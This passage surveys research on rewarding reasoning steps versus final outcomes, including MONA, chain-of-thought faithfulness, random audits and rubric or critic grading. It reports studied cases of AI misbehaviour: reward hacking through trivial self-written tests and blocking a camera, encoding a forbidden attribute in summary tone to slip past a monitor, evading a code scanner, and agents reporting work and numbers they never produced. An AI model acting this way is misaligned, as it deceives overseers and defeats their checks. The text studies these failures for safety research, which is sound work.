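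A program can't compute either label without a*. Suppose the question is whether a country will default on its debt by 2055, and the step to be labelled is "its debt is too large to repay from taxes". A model can continue the argument eight times and produce eight forecasts, but nobody knows which are right. The developer could use the model's own average forecast in place of a*, but the labels would then reward steps that lead to the forecast the model already makes.

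More recent methods also depend on final answers. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that a continuation label measures what comes after a step rather than whether the step is right. They instead train a step scorer directly on whether final answers are correct, on the principle that a solution fails if any step fails. They first used the highest error probability among the steps as the error probability for the whole solution. The scorer then made useful predictions only at the last step, because that was enough to predict whether the answer was correct. A weighted average, with more weight on the steps most likely to be wrong, worked better. Like continuation labels, this method requires knowing which solutions failed, so it doesn't help with questions that haven't resolved.

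### How much data outcome supervision needs

If final answers can train a step scorer, step labels may not contain much extra information. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a version of this. They assume that every step has a true reward, that the outcome R is the sum of those rewards, and that the learner sees only R. The learner chooses the reward function r̂ whose sums best fit the outcomes:

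r̂ = the function r that minimises Σ (r(step 1) + … + r(step H) − R)², summed over all solutions.

A learner can work out which steps are better from the scores of whole solutions, without anyone labelling a step. Suppose a solution with steps A and C scores 2, one with A and D scores 1, and one with B and C also scores 1. Then C is worth 1 more than D, and A is worth 1 more than B, so a solution with B and D should score 0.

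Their theorem covers data that someone has already collected. With n solutions of H steps each, the error in estimating how well a new way of choosing steps would perform is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidate reward functions) / n).

C measures coverage. If the new method takes some step in some situation ten times as often as the method that produced the data, C is at least 10. For a given error, doubling H multiplies the data needed by eight if C stays the same. Researchers had feared that the data needed would grow exponentially with H, because the number of possible solutions does.

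The result requires that the data cover every situation the new method will reach, that the rewards for individual steps sum to the total reward, and that the true reward function be among the candidates. It also requires an outcome for every solution. Under these assumptions, outcome data can be nearly as informative as step data, but the result doesn't help someone who has neither.

If developers can label steps automatically by running continuations, the paper also recommends rewarding a step for how much it changes the chance of success, called its advantage, rather than for the chance of success after it. In the pens example, the chance falls from 0.875 to 0.125 at the second step, so its advantage is −0.75. Rewarding the advantage avoids the worse choices that rewarding the chance itself can lead to.

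### Where outcome supervision breaks down

Later papers have found cases in which step feedback has a large advantage. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that gather their own data as they go. They found that outcomes were again enough with good coverage, but they also constructed a two-step problem in which a learner that sees only the total reward needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d, the number of features that determine the reward. The number grows only with d² if the learner sees a reward for each step.

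Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that long chains of reasoning violate the coverage assumption, because C itself grows exponentially with their length. In Emadi's model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad early step. If a fraction η of the signal survives each step, the signal from a step made d steps before the end shrinks to η^d. In simplified form, n outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about

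ln(n × s) / ln(1/η)

steps before the end, where s is the strength of the signal. With η = 0.85, s = 0.2 and 10,000 outcomes, this comes to 47 steps. Doubling the number of outcomes adds only about four more. With ten outcomes, which is optimistic for 25-year questions about one subject, the limit would be about four steps.

Running many continuations from the same point helps only a little, because their results are correlated, like the answers to forecasting questions that share a cause. Emadi also questions adding up step rewards, since a hundred-step proof with 99 correct steps gets 99% of the possible reward but is still invalid.

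*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies a compromise in which a learner gets a yes-or-no verdict on each segment of its work. If H steps each earn at most r and the work has m segments, the difficulty of learning includes a factor of e^(Hr/(2m)). With Hr = 20, that factor is about 22,000 for a single verdict at the end and about 7 for five verdicts along the way. The paper shows that this exponential growth is unavoidable with yes-or-no feedback. When nearly everything gets a yes, a slightly better attempt seldom changes the verdict, so the learner needs a great many verdicts to detect the improvement.

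These results don't contradict the 2025 theorem, since each drops one of its assumptions. They support checking long arguments at intermediate points, but they assume that the checks are accurate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that if a fraction η of step labels is wrong at random, the saving in data from using them is multiplied by (1 − 2η)². This leaves 64% of the saving when 10% of labels are wrong, and 4% when 40% are wrong. Reviewers judging how the next thirty years will differ from the last could easily have an error rate closer to 40% than to 10%. Their mistakes would also tend to be in the same direction, which is worse than random error because the scorer learns to repeat them.

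### Why developers came to reward final answers

Lightman and colleagues expected their results to encourage developers to adopt process supervision, since it seemed safer and more effective. But developers mostly came to reward correct final answers instead when training models to reason at length before answering. Early examples of such models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did very well on mathematics and programming.

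This is largely because outcomes are convenient to check. A program can compare answers with known ones, or run code against tests, millions of times without anyone reading the attempts. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe such checks as the most direct way to get feedback at scale. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are also hard to hack when the checking program is trustworthy, whereas a process reward model is itself a trained model, with biases that another model can learn to exploit.

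Many developers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need step scores. The model makes several attempts at one problem, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. Training then makes every word of a right attempt more likely, including any mistakes in it.

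If all eight attempts are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. This happens 92% of the time on a problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts. Much of the recent interest in step rewards comes from this weakness. VeriGate keeps the outcome reward and uses a process reward model only when a group's outcomes provide no signal.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, instead train one scorer on both kinds of label. They point out that current models often notice and correct their own mistakes, so it is misleading to treat everything after the first error as wrong. Their scorer estimates two probabilities for each step: b, that it spoils an argument that was sound so far, and c, that it repairs one that was not. If v is the probability that the argument is sound, then

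new v = v × (1 − b) + (1 − v) × c.

With v = 0.9, b = 0.2 and c = 0.5, the new value is 0.77. They used a fifth of OpenAI's human labels, with three solutions labelled only by outcome for each one labelled step by step. They report that the scorer improved on an existing process reward model by an average of 5.6% when it guided a search for solutions and 2.1% when it was used as a reward.

Step rewards can also make a model's reasoning less sound. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model on GSM8K. Rewarding only the steps gave 63.7% correct answers, while rewarding only the final answer gave 53.8%. But when they examined the reasoning on 45 questions, it was logically sound in 22% of cases after step rewards, compared with 40% after outcome rewards and 56% before training. They write in their summary that step rewards lead to more valid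 reasoning, but their figures on logical soundness contradict this.

The reward was the proportion of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length. The model still learned to write long solutions, sometimes repeating steps or contradicting itself. Training with a mixture of 90% step reward and 10% outcome reward produced slightly fewer right answers, 61.1%, but 60% of the model's reasoning was sound. Forty-five questions are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that even a little outcome data, which people training models on thirty-year questions wouldn't have, can keep step rewards from going wrong.

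None of this solves the problem Stuhlmüller and Byun started from. Yang and colleagues say that many important tasks have no exact checks, and that the substitutes, such as models that grade answers against a rubric, are still only proxies for what people want. Since 2024, outcome rewards have made models much better at tasks with answer keys, as Ought had predicted for tasks with plenty of data.

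### Reasoning that doesn't drive the answer

People also read a model's chain of thought to find out what it is doing, for example whether it plans to cheat on a test. This works only if the text reflects how the model reaches its answer. Uesato and colleagues had warned that it might not, because most of the computation happens inside the network.

Rewarding the chain of thought could make this worse. Suppose a model reaches a forecast by copying the consensus, and a process reward model gives low scores to steps where the model discloses this. Training could teach the model to stop copying, or to keep copying but write a plausible analysis of base rates instead of disclosing it. Both earn the same reward, and the second may be easier to learn. If the model learns the second, someone reading its reasoning would find nothing wrong.

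Leaving the reasoning unrewarded doesn't guarantee that it is honest either. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties of their reasoning.

The researchers measured how much the answer depended on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning off after each word or part of a word and making the model answer immediately. They compared the probability it then gave its final answer with the probability it gave that answer after the full reasoning. A model that is as sure at the start as at the end scores zero. To measure whether the reasoning was complete enough to follow, they removed the answer from the text and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if that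 model gave the same answer both times.

After training, the first measure had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. On 18 tasks, the first measure ended below 0.1, so the model had effectively chosen its answer before writing its reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended low, models trained to answer without any reasoning did about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. This suggests that models use their written reasoning when they need it. The models were small and could often solve the puzzles without written reasoning, so the results may overstate the problem for larger models on hard questions.

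Yu and colleagues found two remedies. Training on a small number of good worked examples before reinforcement learning raised both measures, and so did adding the measures to the reward, without reducing accuracy. But the second remedy again puts training pressure on the chain of thought. A model might raise its score by delaying its commitment to an answer rather than by reasoning more, and researchers can't use a measure as an independent check once they have trained a model on it.

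Safety researchers disagree about whether to train models on judgments of their reasoning steps. Lightman and colleagues favoured process supervision partly because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. Others prefer outcome rewards, which put no direct pressure on the chain of thought and so leave it more useful for monitoring. OpenAI's practice in September 2026 was to hide the chain of thought from automated graders. A grader that receives only the answer can't reward reasoning for looking good, but it also can't penalize a right answer that rests on a wrong step, which was the original reason for supervising steps.

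### Private reasoning and submitted steps

Developers can avoid some of this conflict by having the model reason privately, with no reward for what it writes there, and then submit an argument in numbered steps for review. People or a process reward model score only the submitted steps, and monitors read the private reasoning.

For the vaccine forecast, the ministry would review a submitted argument about trial results, death rates and fading protection. It can check the argument's steps even if the model first reached its number another way, as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. The ministry could also do what Reppert and colleagues recommended and have a second model make the forecast from the submitted steps alone.

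If the model's private reasoning shows that it chose a low estimate of deaths to please the ministry and then looked for studies to support it, reviewers should trust the argument less, even if they can't find a wrong step. They would want to know which studies the model left out.

The same weights produce the submitted steps and the private reasoning, so the separation may not be complete. A model that learns to sound careful in its submitted steps may start to sound careful in private too. Developers can test for this by adding a misleading hint, such as a wrong answer attributed to an expert, to questions with known answers. They then check how often the private reasoning mentions the hint when the model follows it. If that rate falls as training on submitted steps continues, the private reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring.

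## Rewarding decisions on foresight alone

A reviewer can check a reasoning step by reading it, but a model that advises a company or a government also proposes actions whose results may take years to arrive. A developer can train such a model on approval, without waiting for those results. An overseer rates each proposal before anyone carries it out, and the developer applies the rating only to the work the model did on that proposal.

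### A business adviser judged in advance

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) describes an AI business adviser that would recommend trades, product launches and hires. The adviser could learn from the returns that follow, or from a supervisor's judgment of each action before it is taken, with AI tools to help the supervisor examine the action thoroughly.

Suppose the adviser proposes a cheaper version of the company's best-selling phone. With outcome-based training, the company launches the phone, waits two years to see the profits, and adjusts the model. With process-based training, a manager estimates how many people would buy the cheaper phone and how many of them would otherwise have bought the expensive one, then rates the proposal, and the model can learn from that rating the same day.

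Ought also described a mixed approach, in which a black-box predictor of long-term results chooses among actions that look about equally good in advance. Past profits then influence the choice, but only among actions that a person already finds acceptable.

Besides the wait, learning from returns has the drawback that it may teach the adviser reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not want. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns from profit and discovers that it can earn money by emailing ransomware. A simple scanner of outgoing code would catch this. But if training also penalizes the agent whenever the scanner flags its code, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An overseer who rates actions in advance has no reason to prefer compressed code, so training on those ratings wouldn't teach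 this trick, even if the overseer had never thought of it.

### The term that MONA drops

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is short-sighted, but the overseer's rating looks ahead.

Let s be the current situation, a an action, and r(s, a) the reward for that action. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the rewards at the following steps, E the expected value, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The two methods choose the action that maximises

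ordinary reinforcement learning: r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

MONA: r(s, a) + A(s, a).

MONA replaces the bracketed later rewards with the approval, A, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

Suppose the adviser first proposes how the company should measure the success of a launch, and then runs the launch. The manager gives 0.8 to counting repeat purchases and 0.4 to counting free sign-ups. The launch would later score 0.5 on repeat purchases but 1.0 on sign-ups, which are easy to collect. If the manager's rating is the first reward and γ is 1, ordinary reinforcement learning compares

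repeat purchases: 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3

free sign-ups: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4

and chooses sign-ups. MONA compares only 0.8 with 0.4 and chooses repeat purchases. The manager's ratings are the same in both cases, but in ordinary reinforcement learning a later reward that the adviser has made easy to earn outweighs them.

In practice, a developer cuts the record of the agent's work into single steps and treats each as a complete task. The usual training procedure then can't pass a later reward back to an earlier step.

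Farquhar and colleagues call a trick like the sign-ups "multi-step reward hacking", because it needs at least two steps, none of which would earn the high score alone. They prove that MONA gives the agent no training incentive to influence later situations or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the current rating, for instance by making a poor proposal sound good.

### Tests in three small environments

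The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same feedback, so in the main comparisons they differed only in whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

**Writing tests and code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The model earned a reward for the share of tests its code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it already solved these problems too well for training to improve it much.

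After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so its code passed by returning the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

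The ratings didn't favour varied tests, since ten copies of a correct test would all be rated correct. MONA did better because it gave the model no reason to make its tests easier. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of removing a bad incentive, but provides little evidence of how well an overseer can look ahead.

The model also sometimes cheated within a single step, by writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. MONA does not prevent this, but the length penalty offset any reward the model gained from it.

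The model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while comparing income with expenses gave the right decision 70% of the time. A second model penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

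Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a nearly perfect score and almost no penalties. The model had learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants, who were marked for rejection in the data, than for Welsh ones. For one applicant whose income barely exceeded her expenses, the summary presented a low debt ratio as a strength when she was listed as Welsh, and an "extremely low margin" as a concern when she was listed as English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's score fell sharply.

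The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. It lost roughly 30 percentage points of accuracy, all of which depended on information the researchers didn't want it to use.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in its tone. The researchers think it tended to avoid the subject before training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce hidden reasoning, but not that the monitor caused the model to hide it.

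In a game on a 4×4 grid, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points for each move. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in.

With MONA, the agent pushed in one box. As training looked more steps ahead, the agent blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, training that looked only one step ahead failed more often, but looking a moderate number of steps ahead still produced good play without cheating. They also used MONA to retrain an agent that had started out always blocking the camera.

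The approval in this game was the exact value of the desired behaviour, plus any errors added afterwards. The overseer of a thirty-year policy cannot calculate that value, and nobody would know how large the errors in the overseer's approval were.

Another test was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried such schemes but ended up bidding to their limits, as they did with MONA. Ordinary training therefore doesn't always produce the kind of scheme that MONA is meant to prevent.

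### What the overseer may use

In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that to rate a proposed action, an overseer may spend thousands of hours researching it, run a prediction market or read the agent's own explanation. But the rating must not depend on the action's actual outcome. This also rules out step scores that a program derives from final results, like those in Math-Shepherd.

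Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of forming the rating, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to a product launch.

| How the overseer rates the launch | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well the overseer could complete the plan alone | Good plans that only the adviser could carry out get low ratings |
| Predicts how useful the launch will be if the adviser continues | The prediction may be wrong |
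| Asks a prediction market or a research team | They may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a trick |
| Completes the plan, perhaps in a simulation, and looks at the result | The adviser can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Has the adviser complete the plan in a simulation | The adviser can learn any trick that works in the simulation |
| Waits for the real result and scores the launch by it | This is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

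They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.

They also tested ratings that depend on results. In a new version of the loan experiment, a separate model with fixed weights read each summary and made the decision, and that decision's score became the summary's rating. Although training still optimized only one step at a time, the model being trained learned to convey nationality through its tone, because this changed the fixed model's decision and so raised the rating.

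Results could also slowly feed back into training through what the overseer learns. Suppose the manager sees reports of record sign-ups from last year's launches and starts rating similar proposals higher. The adviser's past tricks would then influence its training a year late. The company could reduce this risk by having the manager study other companies' launches, which the adviser couldn't have influenced.

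As a compromise, a developer can train on the rewards from a fixed number of steps and use the overseer's rating for everything after that. The business adviser could learn from three months of sales and a manager's forecast of the rest. Like a surrogate outcome, this provides some real feedback, but it also rewards any trick that raises sales within three months. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the effects are hard to predict, because rewards beyond the fixed number of steps still shape how the agent acts at later steps, and those actions affect the rewards that count now.

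### Karnofsky's random audits

Karnofsky (2022) discussed a similar method in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, more than two years before the MONA paper. He explained it further in replies to Steven Byrnes (*All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*). In his description, the AI thinks for a limited time about what to do next, does it, and repeats. Most steps go ahead without an audit. With some probability, an auditor picks a step, has the AI generate several alternatives, and examines the reasoning for each. Training then favours the one the auditor likes best, without anyone knowing how it would have turned out.

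If the auditor checks 1% of steps, a business adviser that takes 10,000 actions needs 100 audits. The adviser can take the other 9,900 actions without an audit, but those actions don't train it.

Byrnes thought the AI also had to be cut off from the outside world while it was thinking. In his example, an AI with internet access is looking for a cheaper way to make lidar, a laser sensor for cars. Before proposing its first step, it hacks into a website to read a textbook on manufacturing costs. The textbook improves the proposal, so the auditor's rating rewards the hacking. Karnofsky replied that developers could restrict what the AI does while it generates alternatives for an audit, without restricting the rest of its work. He later accepted a summary by Byrnes and suggested only a simplification.

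### Opaque steps and persuasive proposals

Byrnes's first objection was that each proposal still comes from an opaque process. Karnofsky replied that the method aims more narrowly to never reward a harmful action because it worked.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes accepts that the method achieves this aim but worries about what the AI learns during long periods of private thought. Planning, inventing new strategies and predicting the auditor's reaction all help the AI write proposals that score well. An auditor's expectations about the future are also related to what happens, so an AI that learns to satisfy the auditor may develop goals about the future itself. If it pursues those goals in a situation unlike its training, a bad rating afterwards may come too late.

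Karnofsky considers this less likely than the problems caused by rewarding unintended results. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA offers no guarantee, since an agent could choose a single action that commits its later selves to its own goals. The disagreement depends partly on how developers will build future systems. Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to be central and says his conclusions may not apply to language models, while Karnofsky was more hopeful about systems that learn mostly by imitating human text.

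Byrnes's second objection was that auditors can be persuaded. Training rewards proposals for looking good, so explanations may gradually turn into manipulation, or even into false claims the auditor can't check. Karnofsky argued that this is unlikely to lead to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes tentatively agreed.

That reply is less reassuring for policy advice, because a persuasive but mistaken pension plan could do great harm without any AI escaping control. Similarly, in the forecasting tournament described earlier, people judged on their process convinced more readers but made less accurate forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent explain its proposal can make this kind of reward hacking more likely. They advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

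In the 2025 discussion under Farquhar and colleagues' post, a commenter asked whether training a computer-using agent this way would produce actions that look good to a judge but don't get anything done. Rohin Shah, one of the MONA researchers, expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. An overseer who mistakenly approves a click on a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page can approve going back at the next step. Shah also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, which seemed safe and would prevent many simple mistakes. Correcting mistakes afterward works when they are quick to notice and easy to reverse, but a country can't easily leave a currency union after joining.

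### What giving up outcomes costs

Byrnes's strongest objection was that rewarding decisions on foresight alone could weaken an advanced AI so much that it couldn't do anything significant. For example, an AI designing an airplane might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This could be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't worked on the design can't tell. The auditor would have to pick it out from thousands or even a million similar-looking proposals, because the AI has no other reason to choose the useful one.

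A related problem arises when an AI asks to buy information, such as a $225 laser safety standard, because it says it is uncertain about the rules. The auditor can't check whether it is uncertain, so training rewards requests that seem informative to the auditor, which may differ from those that would help the AI.

Companies already give up some speed and ambition when they make employees justify decisions in advance. But as Byrnes points out, even an employee who doesn't care about a project knows that someone may reply to an email and that a performance review is coming. The AI he describes would care only about how its next proposal looks in an audit.

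Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, but they prove that it can do better than imitating an expert. Let Q(a) be the expected total return if a company takes action a now and an expert makes every later decision. If the immediate reward plus the approval equals Q(a), MONA chooses the action with the highest Q. The expert's own choice is one of the options, so MONA does at least as well as the expert. If the approval is instead based on perfect later decisions, MONA finds the best possible strategy.

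Real overseers make mistakes. If each rating may be off by up to e in either direction, an agent trained with MONA may choose an action up to 2e worse than the expert's, because the overseer may overrate the agent's action and underrate the expert's. Over T decisions, the loss could reach 2eT. With ten decisions and errors of up to £1 million, the company could end up £20 million worse off than if it had followed the expert. In Byrnes's airplane example, the auditor lacks so much context that e could be very large.

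MONA would also make it hard to discover strategies that nobody understands in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer rating that move beforehand would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues accept missing such strategies where people can't trust the measure of success. The rules of Go determine exactly who has won, but a strange business plan with excellent reported results might be brilliant or might exploit a fault in the reporting.

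A developer who uses MONA therefore gives up the most on tasks with prompt and reliable outcomes. The developer gives up much less on a thirty-year policy, because the final results wouldn't have arrived in time to train the model anyway. The developer would mainly lose early measurements, such as reported accidents in the first year, which an adviser could learn to manipulate.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought AI systems at the time probably didn't need MONA. They recommended better monitoring first, unless even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitors to catch them.

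A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post proposed a variation in which a weaker, more trusted model makes the decisions and a stronger model advises it. Training would reward the stronger model only for how highly the weaker one rates its advice, regardless of how the decisions turn out. The weaker model could both evaluate the advice and act on it, but it could also be easier to fool than a person.

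### A policy adviser's foresight

Suppose the health ministry in the earlier vaccine example asks an AI adviser how to monitor the vaccine after its launch, and later asks whether to offer boosters. If training rewarded high reported protection over the first five years, the adviser could benefit from recommending a survey of only recently vaccinated children. With MONA, experts would rate the monitoring plan before it was used, based on whether they thought it would detect fading protection. Their rating would train only the adviser's work on that plan, and later survey results wouldn't change the rating.

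This also avoids the problem of the missing counterfactual, since nobody has to know how many children would have died without the vaccine. But the adviser then depends on its overseers' view of the future. If they expect protection to keep fading slowly, they may rate boosters as a waste of money, and the adviser will learn not to recommend them. If protection then fades faster than they expected, nothing in the training will correct the adviser.

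The adviser might still improve on its overseers' first judgment by presenting evidence they had missed, such as records of how protection from similar vaccines faded. It could also examine far more options than they could. But training would reward it for a better forecast only if the overseers believed it. Researchers are therefore developing aids such as debate to help overseers judge arguments they couldn't have produced themselves.

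An adviser trained this way can therefore be only as far-sighted as its overseers are after considering its arguments. The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study made good forecasts over a 25-year span, so an adviser might learn something useful about nuclear proliferation from their ratings. The border specialists barely beat the base-rate rule, so an adviser would probably learn little from them about borders in 2050.

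## Judging arguments and research plans without an answer key

An overseer rating a thirty-year policy or a research plan must rely mostly on the argument for it. Researchers have tried to make such ratings more reliable by giving a model a written rubric, training a critic to find errors, and having two models debate in front of a judge. Each method produces a number that a developer can use as a reward, or as the approval in MONA.

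| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who checks the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | A question, an answer and a list of criteria | The share of criteria that the answer meets | People who grade a sample of the same answers |
| Trained critic | A question and an answer | A list of errors and a score | Experts who score the answers themselves, or a second model that checks whether the errors are real |
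| Debate | A question and two opposing answers | The judge's choice between them | Researchers who know the right answer and hide it from the judge |

### A memo that meets every criterion

A person or a model writes a rubric for one question, and a grading model decides which of its criteria an answer meets. The usual reward is

reward = criteria met / all criteria − penalties,

so an answer that meets eight of ten criteria earns 0.8 if it incurs no penalty.

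Suppose the health ministry from the vaccine example is considering a booster ten years after the first dose, and thinks it worth the cost if it prevents at least 500 deaths over the 30 years. Its rubric for a memo might require

1. a recommendation, compared with the main alternative;
2. an estimate of the deaths a booster would prevent, with its main assumption;
3. evidence on how fast protection fades;
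4. a reply to the strongest objection;
5. a finding that would change the recommendation.

This memo meets all five criteria:

> The ministry should not offer a booster. Offering one after ten years would prevent about 360 deaths, fewer than the 500 that would justify the cost. This assumes that protection keeps falling by 3% a year, as it did in the four-year trial. The strongest objection is that protection could fall faster after the trial, but protection from two older vaccines fell at about the same rate for 20 years. The ministry should reconsider if a longer trial finds a faster fall.

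If protection falls by 10% a year after the fourth year, the booster would prevent about 600 deaths and the recommendation is wrong. Both figures assume that a booster restores protection to 90% and that protection then fades as before. Nobody is running the longer trial, and the rubric doesn't require one.

The writer might have picked the two most favourable of six older vaccines. A grader with access to the records could catch this by requiring the memo to cover all six. But if protection from all six had faded slowly, the memo would be well argued and still wrong, and no criterion a grader could apply today would reveal the error.

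### Training on rubric scores

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of reward to train models to write research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal, a rubric and a reference solution from each. The plan writer, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was given only the goal. A copy of the same model, kept unchanged during training, graded each plan. It was also given the rubric and the reference solution, which made grading a plan easier than writing one.

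The grader counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. A plan longer than 750 words lost a full point. In early experiments without this limit, plans grew much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on each criterion and model judges tend to prefer longer text.

Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and rated its plans 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 before training. They usually found its plans sounder, but preferred them only 44% of the time for clarity and 36% for feasibility. They also judged 84% of the rubric criteria necessary for a good plan.

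The grader became less reliable as training went on. Its scores kept rising, but those from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, stopped rising after about 120 steps. The plans had begun to include superfluous details, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version of the plan-writing model from step 100. They point out that a developer training the most capable model would need human experts for this comparison, because no stronger model would exist to grade the plans.

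A panel of three leading models agreed only modestly with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.297. This statistic corrects agreement for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement between graders and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. If the graders choose between two equally common verdicts, a kappa of 0.297 means that they agree about 65% of the time. That is enough to detect an average improvement over hundreds of plans, but it gives little reason to trust the verdict on any single plan.

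After a model had trained only on medical goals, the panel also scored its plans for machine learning goals 15% higher. The model may have learned general planning skills, or it may have learned what graders like regardless of field. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experiment can't show which.

Rubrics can also reward a model for repeating the question. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, half the criteria restate requirements in the research goal, such as that the method be fully automated. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PaperGym* that when a question and its criteria come from the same part of a paper, a model can earn the reward by paraphrasing the question. They took the question from each paper's goal and background and the criteria from its methods and experiments. By their measure, this reduced the share of criteria revealed by the question to 3.7%, compared with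 12–34% in earlier collections.

### Rubrics written with scientists

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists to propose unpublished follow-ups to their papers and to list the conditions a good follow-up must meet. A model drafted the rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts and the task descriptions. Nine AI agents attempted 15 such problems, and GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 resulting papers on whether they were trustworthy, complete and good enough for the scientist.

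None of the papers passed on all three counts, and 114 failed the integrity check. Most often, the paper described work the agent had never done, didn't match the agent's code, or reported numbers that contradicted the agent's logs. A grader can detect these problems without knowing the answer to the research question, as long as it can open the files. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) describes a similar setup for physics research, in which a program compares results with reference values and a grading agent reads the code and logs as well as the paper. Its developers checked the grading agent's grades against an expert audit and also had it grade their own papers.

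Lee and colleagues required a paper to meet every criterion. Even a good paper can fail this standard, because graders make mistakes. If a grader has an independent 3% chance of wrongly failing each of 30 criteria, a flawless paper passes only 40% of the time. To reduce such errors, the judge graded every submission four times and gave written reasons for each verdict, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026).

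GPT-6 Astra, which also did the grading, wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed the integrity check. It may be the most careful agent, or it may grade work like its own more leniently. Having another company's model grade the same papers is one way to find out.

### Training a critic and a prover together

A critic has to find errors without a list of what to look for. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a critic for mathematical proofs and then used it to train a model that writes proofs.

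Mathematicians first scored proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound apart from minor errors, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The critic, which DeepSeek called a verifier, read each problem and proof without a reference solution, listed any errors and predicted the score. Its reward was

1 − |predicted score − expert's score|.

This left a loophole, because a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the errors. The mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's error reports, and DeepSeek trained a "meta-verifier" to predict those scores. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's accuracy score by the meta-verifier's score to set its reward, so an accurate prediction with invented errors earned little. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But the verifier had trained on the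 meta-verifier's feedback, so part of the increase could come from learning which reports the meta-verifier scores highly.

The prover then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. If s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the prover's own score and m the quality of the assessment, the reward for a correctly formatted answer is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

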